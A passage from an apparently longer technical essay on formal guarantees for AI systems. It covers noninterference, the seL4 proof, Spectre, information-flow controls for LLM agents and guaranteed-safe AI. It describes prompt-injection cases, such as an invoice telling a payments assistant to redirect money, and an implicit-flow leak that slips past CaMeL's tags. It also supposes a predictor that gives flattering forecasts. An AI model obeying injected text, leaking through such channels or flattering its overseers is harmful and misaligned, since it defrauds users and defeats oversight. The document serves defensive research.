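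- The supplier files a document, the manager files two, and the supplier files another. The supplier sees the numbers 1 and 4.
- Without the manager's commands, the supplier files two documents and sees the numbers 1 and 2.

The results differ, so the system fails the test. The supplier can work out that somebody filed two documents in between, although he cannot open them. A dishonest program running under the manager's name could also use the numbers to send the supplier messages, filing one document for a 1 and none for a 0.

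Giving each user a separate counter fixes the problem. The supplier's counter then goes up only when he files something, so after any sequence w it equals the number of his own commands in w. Removing the manager's commands does not change that number, so the supplier sees the same thing with or without them.

The supplier's record of the numbers 1 and 4 does not by itself prove a leak. A system that numbered documents in steps of three would show him 1 and 4 whether or not the manager did anything. By contrast, one log with a payment of 6,000 euros refutes the claim that no payment exceeds 5,000. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word *hyperproperty* in 2008 for properties of sets of runs, and noninterference is the usual example.

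An auditor who suspects that a stranger's e-mail steered a payment has to run the assistant again without the e-mail and compare the results. A guard that checks payments as they happen has only one run, so it cannot make this comparison. It has to enforce a stricter rule on each run, chosen so that runs that obey the rule cannot differ in the forbidden way.

### A stranger's text and the payee

In the invoice example, the stranger takes the high user's place and the payment instructions take the place of what the low user sees. Write x ≈ x′ if two input sequences are identical except for the text of strangers' e-mails. The requirement is

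∀x ∀x′ (x ≈ x′ → payees(f(x)) = payees(f(x′))).

Security specialists call this version *integrity* and the version about secrets *confidentiality*, but the mathematics is the same. If the assistant chooses its words partly at random, two runs may differ even when the e-mails are identical. The definition then has to require that each possible list of payees be exactly as likely with one text as with the other.

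A strict rule against influence can stop the assistant from doing its job, since genuine invoices also arrive by e-mail. The managers must therefore decide which influences to allow. If an invoice can determine which of the 40 payees the assistant pays, the invoice's author has log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of influence over that choice. The company could instead have a manager name the order to pay, take the payee from the company's record of that order, and take only the amount and invoice number from the invoice. The text of the invoice would then affect the amount but not the payee.

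### The proof for seL4

In the 2013 paper *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported a machine-checked proof of a property of this kind for the operating-system kernel seL4, covering all 8,830 lines of its C code. The kernel divides programs into compartments called partitions, and a written policy lists which partitions may send information to which others. In the paper's two-partition example, the first may send information to the second, but not the reverse.

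The theorem compares two possible states of the machine that look the same to a partition p, to the scheduler that chooses which partition runs next, and to every partition that the policy allows to send information to p. After the machine runs for any number of steps from each state, the resulting states still look the same to p. In the example, nothing in the second partition can affect what the first can observe, even if every program in both partitions is malicious and they all cooperate.

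Murray and colleagues saved much work by proving this about a shorter description of the kernel, then using an earlier proof that the C code does only what the description allows. This step is straightforward for most properties, but not for secrecy. If the description allows the kernel to answer a request with either 0 or 1, code that answers with a secret bit fits the description and leaks the secret. The group therefore had to remove from the description every free choice that a program could observe, which took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months.

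The work also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that gave up its own reference could find out whether another partition still held one. The group solved this by requiring a spare copy of each shared reference, kept where no program can reach it, so that the last one never disappears.

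The proof's assumptions about how the owner sets up the system include having the spare copies and switching off every interrupt except the clock's. The proof also assumes that the start-up code, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware work correctly, and that no device writes directly to memory. In 2013 it also assumed that the compiler worked correctly, but according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic check of the compiled code has since removed that assumption for some processors.

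The proof does not cover fine-grained timing. A partition can make a request to the kernel just before its turn ends, so that the next partition starts late and may detect the delay. Programs can also affect one another's speed through shared caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data. Murray and colleagues think that nobody can fully remove such channels from modern commodity hardware, and that owners can at best slow them down. The seL4 project lists as an assumption that its hardware model includes every channel, and comments, "We know this not to be the case."

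### The processor flaws of 2018

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that let programs read data they had no right to read. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and works ahead. If the guess turns out wrong, it discards the results, but whatever it fetched stays in the cache. In outline, an attack goes like this:

1. The attacker gets the processor to work ahead on instructions that read a secret byte.
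2. Those instructions use the byte as a position in a table of 256 entries. If the byte is 83, the processor loads entry 83 into the cache.
3. The processor finds that it should not have run the instructions and discards their results.
4. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each entry. Entry 83 comes back fastest, so the byte was 83.

Proofs like the one for seL4 assume that a program can get information only from the registers and memory it has permission to read. This assumption was false on the affected processors. The theorems were still true of the formal description, but they did not show that secrets were safe on those chips.

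The flaws also weaken the argument that a description of a processor is easy to trust because engineers can test the chip against it. The affected chips produced the results their descriptions specified, but the descriptions left out the traces in the cache, so testing the results alone would not have found the flaws. A proof about secrets has to cover everything an attacker can measure, including such traces, although a proof that a program never crashes can safely ignore them.

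### Flow rules for AI agents

Any text that a language model reads may influence any text that it writes. Researchers who want guarantees about information flow in AI agents therefore assume that a model that has read a stranger's e-mail may do whatever the stranger wants, and they put the controls in ordinary software around the model. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, take this approach.

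*CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, explains how CaMeL works. Suppose a manager asks the payments assistant to pay the printing firm's latest invoice.

1. A planning model sees the manager's request and no e-mail. It writes a short program that looks up the firm in the payee list, fetches its latest invoice, extracts the amount and pays it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
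3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a tag to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy function inspects the tags and allows or denies the action.

If the invoice contains the sentence "send the money to this account instead", the planning model never reads it. The second model may follow that instruction, but the most it can do is return a wrong amount.

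*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together, states that untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the program takes but cannot add a new one. This guarantee is weaker than noninterference, and how much weaker depends on the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer's screen. Plans for these agents average 24.2 branches that depend on a language model's answer, compared with 1.9 in plans for AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack. If a run made 24 independent yes-or-no choices of this kind, untrusted content could steer it along any of 2²⁴ (about 17 million) paths.

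*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that lets the model plan step by step as it learns more. FIDES labels each piece of data with whether its source is trusted and who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document, and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a text that draws on both.

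When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. A policy can then require a message's recipient to come from trusted data but let its text come from anywhere. If the planning model needs a fact from a variable, an isolated model can read the variable and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer limits the influence that whoever wrote the data has on the plan to one bit.

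Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality property called *explicit secrecy*, which prevents the agent from copying secret data into public places. The agent's choice and order of tools may still reveal something about that data to an observer. They considered full noninterference too restrictive, because it would in effect stop an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

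They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks across four simulated settings. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. "Checks" means the software enforces the policies.

| Planner | Successful attacks, all settings | Banking tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 152 | 98.8% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.5% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 65.0% |
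| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 52.5% |

Costa and colleagues corrected the attack counts by hand. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, but they judged these harmless or wrongly scored. The zeros are also partly due to their labeling, because they marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

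The loss in completed tasks has probably shrunk, since GPT-4o is an old model. With o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES with checks completed 16 per cent more tasks on average than the basic planner with checks. Even a perfect model would complete fewer tasks under the policies, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to block.

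### A leak that the labels miss

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's tags can miss a leak. Their example uses a trick known since the 1970s. An attacker wants to know whether a customer's balance is above 10,000 euros. The program's two variables, a and b, both start as true and public. The rows show what happens at each step in two runs.

| Step | Balance above 10,000 | Balance 10,000 or less |
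|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above 10,000, set a to false | a is false and secret | a is still true and public |
| If a is true, set b to false | Skipped, so b is still true and public | b is false and public |
| If b is true, e-mail the attacker | The e-mail goes out | No e-mail goes out |

In both runs b has a public tag, so the policy allows the e-mail, but the attacker learns the answer from whether an e-mail arrives. CaMeL's interpreter changes a variable's tag only when the program assigns to it, and in the first run the program skips the assignment to b. One can see the flaw only by comparing the two runs.

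The standard fix is to stop the program whenever a condition that depends on a secret is about to change something public. Here it would stop at the first step if the balance were above 10,000. An attacker who notices that the program stopped still learns one bit. Most flow guarantees allow this leak, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL runs inside a loop that retries after a failure, so an attacker could learn a new bit on each attempt.

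Leaks of a single bit add up over many messages. An assistant that leaks one bit per message leaks 1,250 bytes over 10,000 messages, or roughly 200 words of English.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, in which every value has a label and every step passes the labels on. Their main theorem is a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. It allows for random outputs and for runs that stop early. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of a visible outcome q in two cases that differ only in hidden data, and let div(μ) and div(ν) be the probabilities that the run never finishes. Then

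½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν))/2,

where the sum is over all visible outcomes. If runs always finish, the right-hand side is zero and the two cases look identical. If 2 per cent of runs fail to finish in one case and 4 per cent in the other, the distance on the left is at most 3 per cent.

The theorems and the software that calls the model are both written in Lean. Garby and colleagues believe theirs is the first agent harness with machine-checked security theorems about its running code. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL without its policy checks, and enabling those checks halves CaMeL's score. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The theorem does not rule out every successful attack, because it concerns influence, and a programmer can deliberately allow some influence.

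### Deliberate exceptions

Useful systems need such exceptions. For example, a login page that replies "wrong password" reveals that the password isn't the one entered. *Declassification* is the deliberate release of secret information, and *endorsement* is the decision to treat untrusted information as trusted. The payments company might endorse an invoice number once the gateway has matched it to an open order.

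FIDES can allow an exception for small answers, on the grounds that a yes or no gives a stranger little influence, although Costa and colleagues did not use this exception in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that anyone who later examines a run cannot tell an intended exception from a leak. In LLMbda, a programmer must write "endorse" at each exception, so a reviewer can find them all. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing untrusted data leaves the guarantee about secrets intact. However, the number of bits in an answer does not measure the harm it can do, since the one-bit answer to "Have the goods arrived?" can release 5,000 euros.

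### Checks that sometimes fail

Many exceptions depend on a check that makes mistakes, such as a tool that removes personal details from a document before it goes to a supplier. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, June 2026), from Google and two universities, computes the worst-case probability of a violation.

Suppose the assistant cleans three files with a tool that fails 1 per cent of the time, and then sends all three. A leak occurs if any of the cleanings fails, and the probability of that is at most

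0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03.

This bound holds however the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. If the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 per cent, just under the bound.

Independence matters much more when the same file goes through the tool three times, because a leak then happens only if all three attempts fail. If the failures were independent, the chance of a leak would be one in a million. But a tool that misses an unusual phone number once will probably miss it again, so the true risk could be as high as 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times greater.

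The paper's example combines the two cases. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9, and file B with probability 0.2. The assistant cleans A with a tool that fails with probability 0.1, joins the result to B and sends it.

- The cleaned copy of A is sensitive only if A was sensitive and the tool failed, so the probability is at most 0.1, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1.
- The joined file is sensitive if either part is, so the probability is at most 0.1 + 0.2, or 30 per cent.

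If a company that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30 per cent or more assumed independence, it would calculate the risk as 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018, or 27.2 per cent, and let this transfer through.

For longer chains of actions, an exact calculation has to consider every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each event added. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead use an approximation that never comes out below the exact worst case. They tested it on recorded runs of agents, with a limit of 20 per cent on the risk. On one set of runs, a method that assumes events are independent blocked 60 per cent of the runs it should have blocked. Their method blocked all of them and took about a fifth of a second on average. These scores measure agreement with the exact worst-case calculation. The tests used randomly generated failure rates, so the results do not show how many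 real leaks the method would prevent.

To obtain real failure rates, Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend testing each tool and using a statistical upper limit. If a tool fails none of 300 trials, the company can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent on documents like those in the trials. They also assume that an attacker cannot make the tool fail more often. They write that this is justified if the tool receives input only from trusted sources, or if its makers have trained it to withstand the changes an attacker can make, but they do not test whether real tools meet either condition. The assumption is hardest to defend when the tool reads text that a stranger wrote, which is also when the company most needs it.

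The bound can also become useless over a long run, because it adds up the failure rates of the steps. If 100 steps each fail 1 per cent of the time, the bound reaches 100 per cent, and the company can lower it only by showing how the failures are related.

### Harm through permitted flows

A flow policy prevents only the influences it forbids. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, the user asks for a summary of three e-mails, one of which contains an instruction to leave the summary empty. The message still goes to the right person, so the policy allows it, and a manager may conclude that nothing needs her attention. Similarly, if the assistant is allowed to take the amount from the printing firm's invoice, the firm can bill 4,900 euros for a job priced at 490, unless the gateway also compares the amount with the order.

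An agent can also make a bad decision from trusted data. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because strangers can write them. The model judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password. AgentDojo counted the task as a success and the agent broke no rule, but the same reasoning would lead it to change the password after any large payment, even an ordinary one.

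Finally, people decide which data counts as trusted. Under the policy, account numbers in the company's own records count as trusted, so the policy does not stop a fraudster who has tricked the records clerk into changing one.

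## Proving consequences against a model of the environment

A flow policy can stop a stranger's e-mail from determining who gets paid, but it cannot guarantee that the company owes the money. Proving that would require an environment model of the warehouse, the clerks and the bank, much as McCarthy needed a theory of pilots and aeroplanes. In 2024 seventeen researchers, including Jeannette Wing, proposed such proofs as a general approach to making AI systems safe.

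### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee needs three components:

1. An environment model, which they call a world model, describes what would happen in the world after each output of the AI system.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in terms of the states that the environment model describes.
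3. A verifier produces evidence, which outsiders can check, that the system meets the specification in the environment model. The evidence may be a proof that violations never happen, or an upper limit on their probability.

In the formal version, S is the set of states of the world, A the set of actions, and O the set of things that the AI system may observe. For a state s and an action a, the environment model m gives

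m(s, a) ⊆ Δ(O × S),

where Δ(O × S) is the collection of all probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. The specification ψ turns an AI system π and an environment model m into a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of harm that m allows. The verifier computes or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if the result lies within agreed limits.

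The environment model gives a set of distributions because people often cannot name a single probability. If the company's records show that one crate in 1,000 is empty and the clerk signs for it anyway, the environment model can use that figure. If the records are poor, the company may be confident only that the figure is between 0 and 1 in 1,000, and the verifier has to check the whole range. With 250 crates a year and an assistant that pays whenever the clerk has signed, the probability of at least one wrong payment in a year is at most 250 × 0.001, or 25 per cent.

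Dalrymple and colleagues rank environment models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. Causal models that experts have audited rank higher, and models proven to simplify the laws of physics without leaving out anything that could happen rank higher still. The top level has no environment model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Output properties belong at this level. A developer may mix levels, for example by describing sensors strictly and people loosely.

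A possible alternative is to extract a readable program from the neural network and prove properties of that program. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than any program that plays chess well, so a readable environment model may be easier to get than a readable AI system. This is plausible for chess, which has written rules, but nobody has written down the rules that govern the warehouse.

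Their examples show how much the difficulty of modelling the environment varies. For an AI system that translates a program from one language to another, the environment model only has to state which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. For one that designs ways to stabilise the climate, it has to describe how the climate responds to each intervention. The definition also requires the environment model to cover every effect that matters to the specification. This is as demanding as requiring a complete list of channels, which Lampson thought nobody could compile rigorously.

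Dalrymple works at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. ARIA set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue this approach. ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) cites, among other things, a competition for tools that verify neural networks and the use of machine learning to control plasma in a fusion reactor.

### Collision avoidance: the rules for the networks

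Researchers have analysed the neural networks of one aviation system, ACAS Xu, both with and without an environment model. ACAS Xu, an early prototype at the time, tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers first stored the advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes. Because that might be too much for certified aircraft hardware, researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes.

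The networks receive the distance to the intruder, its direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same height, and the previous advice. The five possible pieces of advice are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong one is 3.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten rules for the networks and built a tool that searches for an input that breaks a rule. If the search shows that no such input exists, the rule holds.

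| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet straight ahead and approaching fast, never advise "clear of conflict" | Held in all 42 networks checked |
| If the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away and approaching from the left, advise a strong right turn | Held in the one network checked |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice | Broken by 35 of 36 networks |
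| If the heights differ greatly, never advise a strong turn | Search ran out of time |
| If the heights differ greatly and the last advice was a weak left turn, repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | Broken by the one network checked |

Katz and colleagues later decided that breaking the third rule was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. In that case the rule needed correcting. They also warn that their tool rounds numbers as it calculates, so a result of "held" is not strictly a proof.

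The proofs required no assumptions about pilots or how aircraft fly. The rules only specify ranges for the inputs, and the results do not show whether following the network's advice avoids collisions. In the first rule, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more, so they meet within 0.93 seconds. In that time a strong turn moves an aircraft about 22 feet sideways. If the two are at the same height, they will pass dangerously close whatever the network advises. Katz and colleagues did not claim to have proved that the advice prevents collisions, and suggested checking this in later work.

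### Collision avoidance: the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together as a closed loop, where each turn changes the networks' next input. They defined a near collision as the aircraft being at the same height and less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart. By this definition, the second rule in the table applies only when a near collision is already happening.

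Their environment model makes these assumptions:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The unmanned aircraft also keeps a constant speed, and follows each piece of advice exactly and at once.
- The sensors make no errors.
- The networks give new advice once a second, and the analysis checks the distance between the aircraft at the same moments.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from the near collisions:

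1. They divided all possible near collisions into about 1.27 million groups according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft and the last advice.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept only the ones in which the networks would really have given that advice.
4. They repeated this until nothing was left, which proves that the group cannot occur, or until the trail led back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. In that case they had found a route from a safe start to a near collision.

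The researchers rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, to keep the number of situations finite. Whenever they found a route to a near collision, they replayed it with the original networks without rounding.

The search found real failures in less than a minute. In one, the unmanned aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turns it back into the path. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near collisions when the aircraft were at the same height, and fewer than one per ten batches when their heights were converging.

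They then considered only fast aircraft and proved that, at speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second, the version with rounded inputs never gets into a near collision. At 964 feet a second, just below that range, they found a failure of the original networks.

The proof for fast aircraft does not cover the time between checks. An aircraft flying at 1,000 feet a second towards an oncoming intruder crosses the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in a second or less, so a near collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to cover this time.

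Favourable assumptions about the environment make a failure more convincing and a proof of safety less so. A real system will sometimes meet an intruder that flies straight, and it ought to be safe at least in that case. Real intruders also turn, and a proof that assumes straight flight does not cover them when they do. In general, a proof covers only the behaviours that the environment model allows, which may not include all those that can really occur.

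- If R ⊆ B, a proof that covers all of B also holds in the real world.
- If B ⊆ R, any failure found in the environment model can also happen in the real world.

A small, realistic B can work for finding failures, but a guarantee requires a B that is too large rather than too small.

### A pilot who may be slow

A cautious environment model can be simple. Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly straight at each other. Ours has a remote pilot and flies at 400 feet a second. The intruder flies at an unknown speed of up to 1,200 feet a second. When the system orders a turn, the pilot reacts after an unknown delay of at most five seconds, turns at 3 degrees a second for seven seconds, and then holds the new course.

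An aircraft that flies at speed v and turns at ω radians a second moves sideways by

(v/ω)(1 − cos ωt)

in t seconds. Three degrees is 0.0524 radians, so in seven seconds our aircraft moves 507 feet sideways, which is just outside the danger zone. From the order to the end of the turn takes at most 5 + 7 = 12 seconds. During that time the distance between the aircraft shrinks by at most 12 × (400 + 1,200) = 19,200 feet. If the system gives the order while they are at least that far apart, the intruder cannot reach our aircraft before it is out of the way.

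The guarantee holds for every delay up to five seconds and every speed up to 1,200, so it doesn't require an accurate theory of how pilots react. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in general this way. They doubt that anyone could build a readable and accurate model of human behaviour, which would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence. It is much easier to list the behaviours people might show and have the verifier check each one.

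If the pilot may take 20 seconds to react, the system has to give the order 43,200 feet away, and it will order many unnecessary turns. If the intruder may also turn towards our aircraft, the guarantee no longer holds. Bak and Tran note that no such system can be safe against a faster aircraft that is trying to hit ours. The environment model therefore has to leave out deliberate pursuit, so the proof does not cover attacks.

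Learned environment models can be used with similar caution. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes methods that retain every environment model that is consistent with the data so far, and accept a change to the AI system only if it is provably an improvement in all of them. These methods need a lot of data and do not yet scale to complicated settings.

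### How small errors add up

Suppose a verifier has proved that the probability of harm over H steps is at most p in the environment model, but the environment model is slightly wrong. At every step, its probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most e in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If e is 0.001 and the environment model gives an event a probability of 2 per cent, the real probability is between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent.

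We can judge what the proof still guarantees by imagining two runs of the same AI system from the same starting state, one in the environment model and one in the real world.

1. As long as the two runs have been identical so far, the AI system faces the same situation in both, and can make the same choice. The probabilities for the next state differ by at most e. By a standard result in probability, one can pair the random outcomes of the two runs so that the next states differ with probability at most e.
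2. The probability that the runs differ at any point in H steps is therefore at most e added up H times, or He.
3. If the runs never differ, harm occurs in both or in neither. Harm in the real run therefore requires either harm in the environment model, which has probability at most p, or a difference between the runs.

It follows that

real probability of harm ≤ p + He.

Suppose p is one in a million and the payments assistant makes 40 payments on each of 250 working days, so H is 10,000 for a year.

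| Error per step, e | He | Limit on the real probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | None, since every probability is at most 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | About 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | About 0.1% |

Even in the last row, the limit is about 1,000 times the probability proved by the verifier. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the environment model, so a better proof would hardly reduce it.

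Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system with a proof of safety stays safe with probability at least (1 − e)^H. With e limited to 1 in 10,000, that is 37 per cent here, which leaves up to a 63 per cent chance of harm. A real environment could reach 63 per cent if every payment carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of some disaster that the environment model omits. But many errors in an environment model have nothing to do with harm, and the formula counts them all as harmful.

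The error must also be small in every state that the system can reach, including states that nobody has observed. This is hard to ensure for a system that looks for the best way to do its job, because it may favour states in which the environment model is too optimistic. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse delivery robot has learned its environment model mostly in the main corridor. It finds a shortcut that looks fast and safe in the environment model but has forklifts on it.

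Developers can lower the limit in three ways. They can reduce e, although an error of 1 in 10 million would be difficult to measure. They can widen the set of behaviours that the environment model allows, since e then counts only the distance from the real probabilities to the nearest allowed ones. Or they can shorten H. With e at 1 in 10,000 and an H of 40 payments, the limit for a single day is about 0.4 per cent, but over 250 such days the total returns to 100 per cent unless somebody looks for errors and corrects them between days.

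### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

Critics doubt that anyone can build useful environment models. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs need completely specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not have. Even with such rules, Dickson adds, it would be very hard to get models and data about the starting conditions accurate enough for strong guarantees about the real world.

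Steve Omohundro, one of the seventeen, answered the point about rules by arguing that physicists know the laws that govern matter under everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules based on those laws and on experiments. He added that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design a system with its proof in mind. Omohundro and Max Tegmark propose starting with simple devices, such as sensors and memory chips, and proving from physics that they meet their specifications. Engineers would then combine these devices into larger systems whose proofs rely on the proofs of the parts.

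The point about starting conditions is harder to answer, and Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede it. They write that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Omohundro's answer works well for locks, sensors and processors, but much less well for bodies and people, since nobody can work out from the laws of physics alone whether the delivery driver is in a hurry.

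Replying to Omohundro's (2024) *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, Jobst Heitzig said that people can only prove things about a formal model, and that since every model is wrong to some extent, it is unclear what a guarantee guarantees. The limit p + He is a partial answer, because it shows how much of the guarantee remains after an error of a given size. Heitzig also distrusts probabilities for human behaviour and for unique large-scale events, and suggested using the worst case for these, as in the example of the slow pilot.

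Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, makes a related objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks that a proof relative to an environment model does not solve the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit", because the developers have to convince everybody that the model matches the world. He would prefer them to spend the time on threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about each possibility.

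He is right that the problem moves, but sometimes it moves to a place where it is easier to solve. It is hard to determine whether 45 neural networks will ever steer an aircraft into a collision, and 1.5 million simulations gave a poor answer. It is easier to determine how fast intruders fly and how long pilots take to react, because people can measure both. Bridge builders also benefited from a theory that was not exact. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped as well. For the clerk who may sign for an empty crate, the new question is about as hard as the old one, and threat modelling may be a better use of the company's time.

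Hatfield-Dodds's argument is most persuasive about DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and objects that biologists do not even know what much of the material in human cells does. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more modest goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, engineers could prove this property of the machine's output without a theory of biology, but the machine could still make a harmful sequence that is not on the list.

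He also objects that even a small language model is far too large for current verification tools, and that a proof treating its rounded numbers as exact would be irrelevant. These objections count against proofs about the whole network, but less against a design in which the verifier checks each proposed action before it takes effect, as the payments gateway does. This is because Dalrymple and colleagues do not require anyone to understand the AI system itself.

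Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the environment must be possible. But if such a model is inside a neural network, people may be unable to read or check it. A proof of safety may also need a more accurate model than an attack does, because the proof has to rule out every harmful plan, while the attack needs only one plan to work.

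Their other reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and an environment model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but some approaches rely on far fewer assumptions than others. The gateway's daily limit, for example, needs only a few assumptions about the bank and the company's account, and none about warehouses or suppliers.

The post *Why Theorems* defends proofs from assumptions known to be false. It argues that proving software accepts correction in a world that obeys Newton's physics could be strong evidence that it does so in the real, quantum world. This defence works when whatever the model leaves out does not affect the property being proved, as with Smith's traffic lights. Quantum effects hardly matter to the distance between two aircraft, but they matter a great deal to how a transistor works. A commenter objected that any method that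 does not learn from results along the way will miss something important. Developers can both prove what they can and correct the environment model when events contradict it.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A neural network trained to serve as the environment model may make systematic errors. Suppose a company rewards a forecasting system whenever its forecasts please managers. Training may then produce reassuring forecasts, and a verifier that relies on those forecasts could approve harmful actions.

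Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a way to train a predictor without this incentive. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, was also one of the seventeen. The predictor answers questions such as "how probable is y, given x?" Its training aims at the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from certain starting beliefs and a fixed body of data. Two features of the design are meant to keep the predictor honest:

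- The data distinguish facts from claims. A supplier's e-mail enters as "the supplier wrote that the crate was full", and the system has to infer whether the crate was full. Without this step, a system trained on people's writing might learn to imitate their aims and their lies.
- The effects of a prediction never count in training. A forecast that leads to a good result for somebody earns nothing for doing so.

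A guard uses the predictor to check each answer before anybody sees it. It compares the *log-odds* of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), if the system gives the answer with the log-odds if the system withholds it. If answering raises the probability of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the log-odds rise by about 0.70. If it raises the probability from 40 to 50 per cent, they rise by only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard would withhold the first answer and release the second, even though the second adds ten times as much risk. A developer who uses such a guard therefore needs to consider harms that are already likely.

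Bengio and colleagues' main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause more than a set amount of harm even behind the guard. To get a harmful plan past the guard, a predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Training does not reward this pattern, so it could arise only by accident. If a plan needed 100 such underestimates, and each had an independent chance of one half, the chance of all 100 would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. But if one flaw in training could cause all 100 at once, the chance would be that of the one flaw occurring. The theorem assumes that such accidents are rare, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this without having built the system. They specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but do not give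 a finished procedure for it.

The theorem measures harm by the posterior, which may differ from the truth. If nothing in the data suggests that clerks ever sign for empty crates, the posterior may put the chance at 1 in 100,000 when it is really 1 in 100. An honest predictor will output 1 in 100,000, the guard will release the payment, and the theorem will still be true. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes due to too little data, as well as deliberate misuse. More computing power brings the predictor closer to the posterior, but only better data can make the posterior more accurate.

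## Checking the environment model before and during use

Because an environment model can be wrong, people have to compare it with the world before they rely on a proof, and keep comparing while the system runs.

### Two ways for a simulation to be wrong

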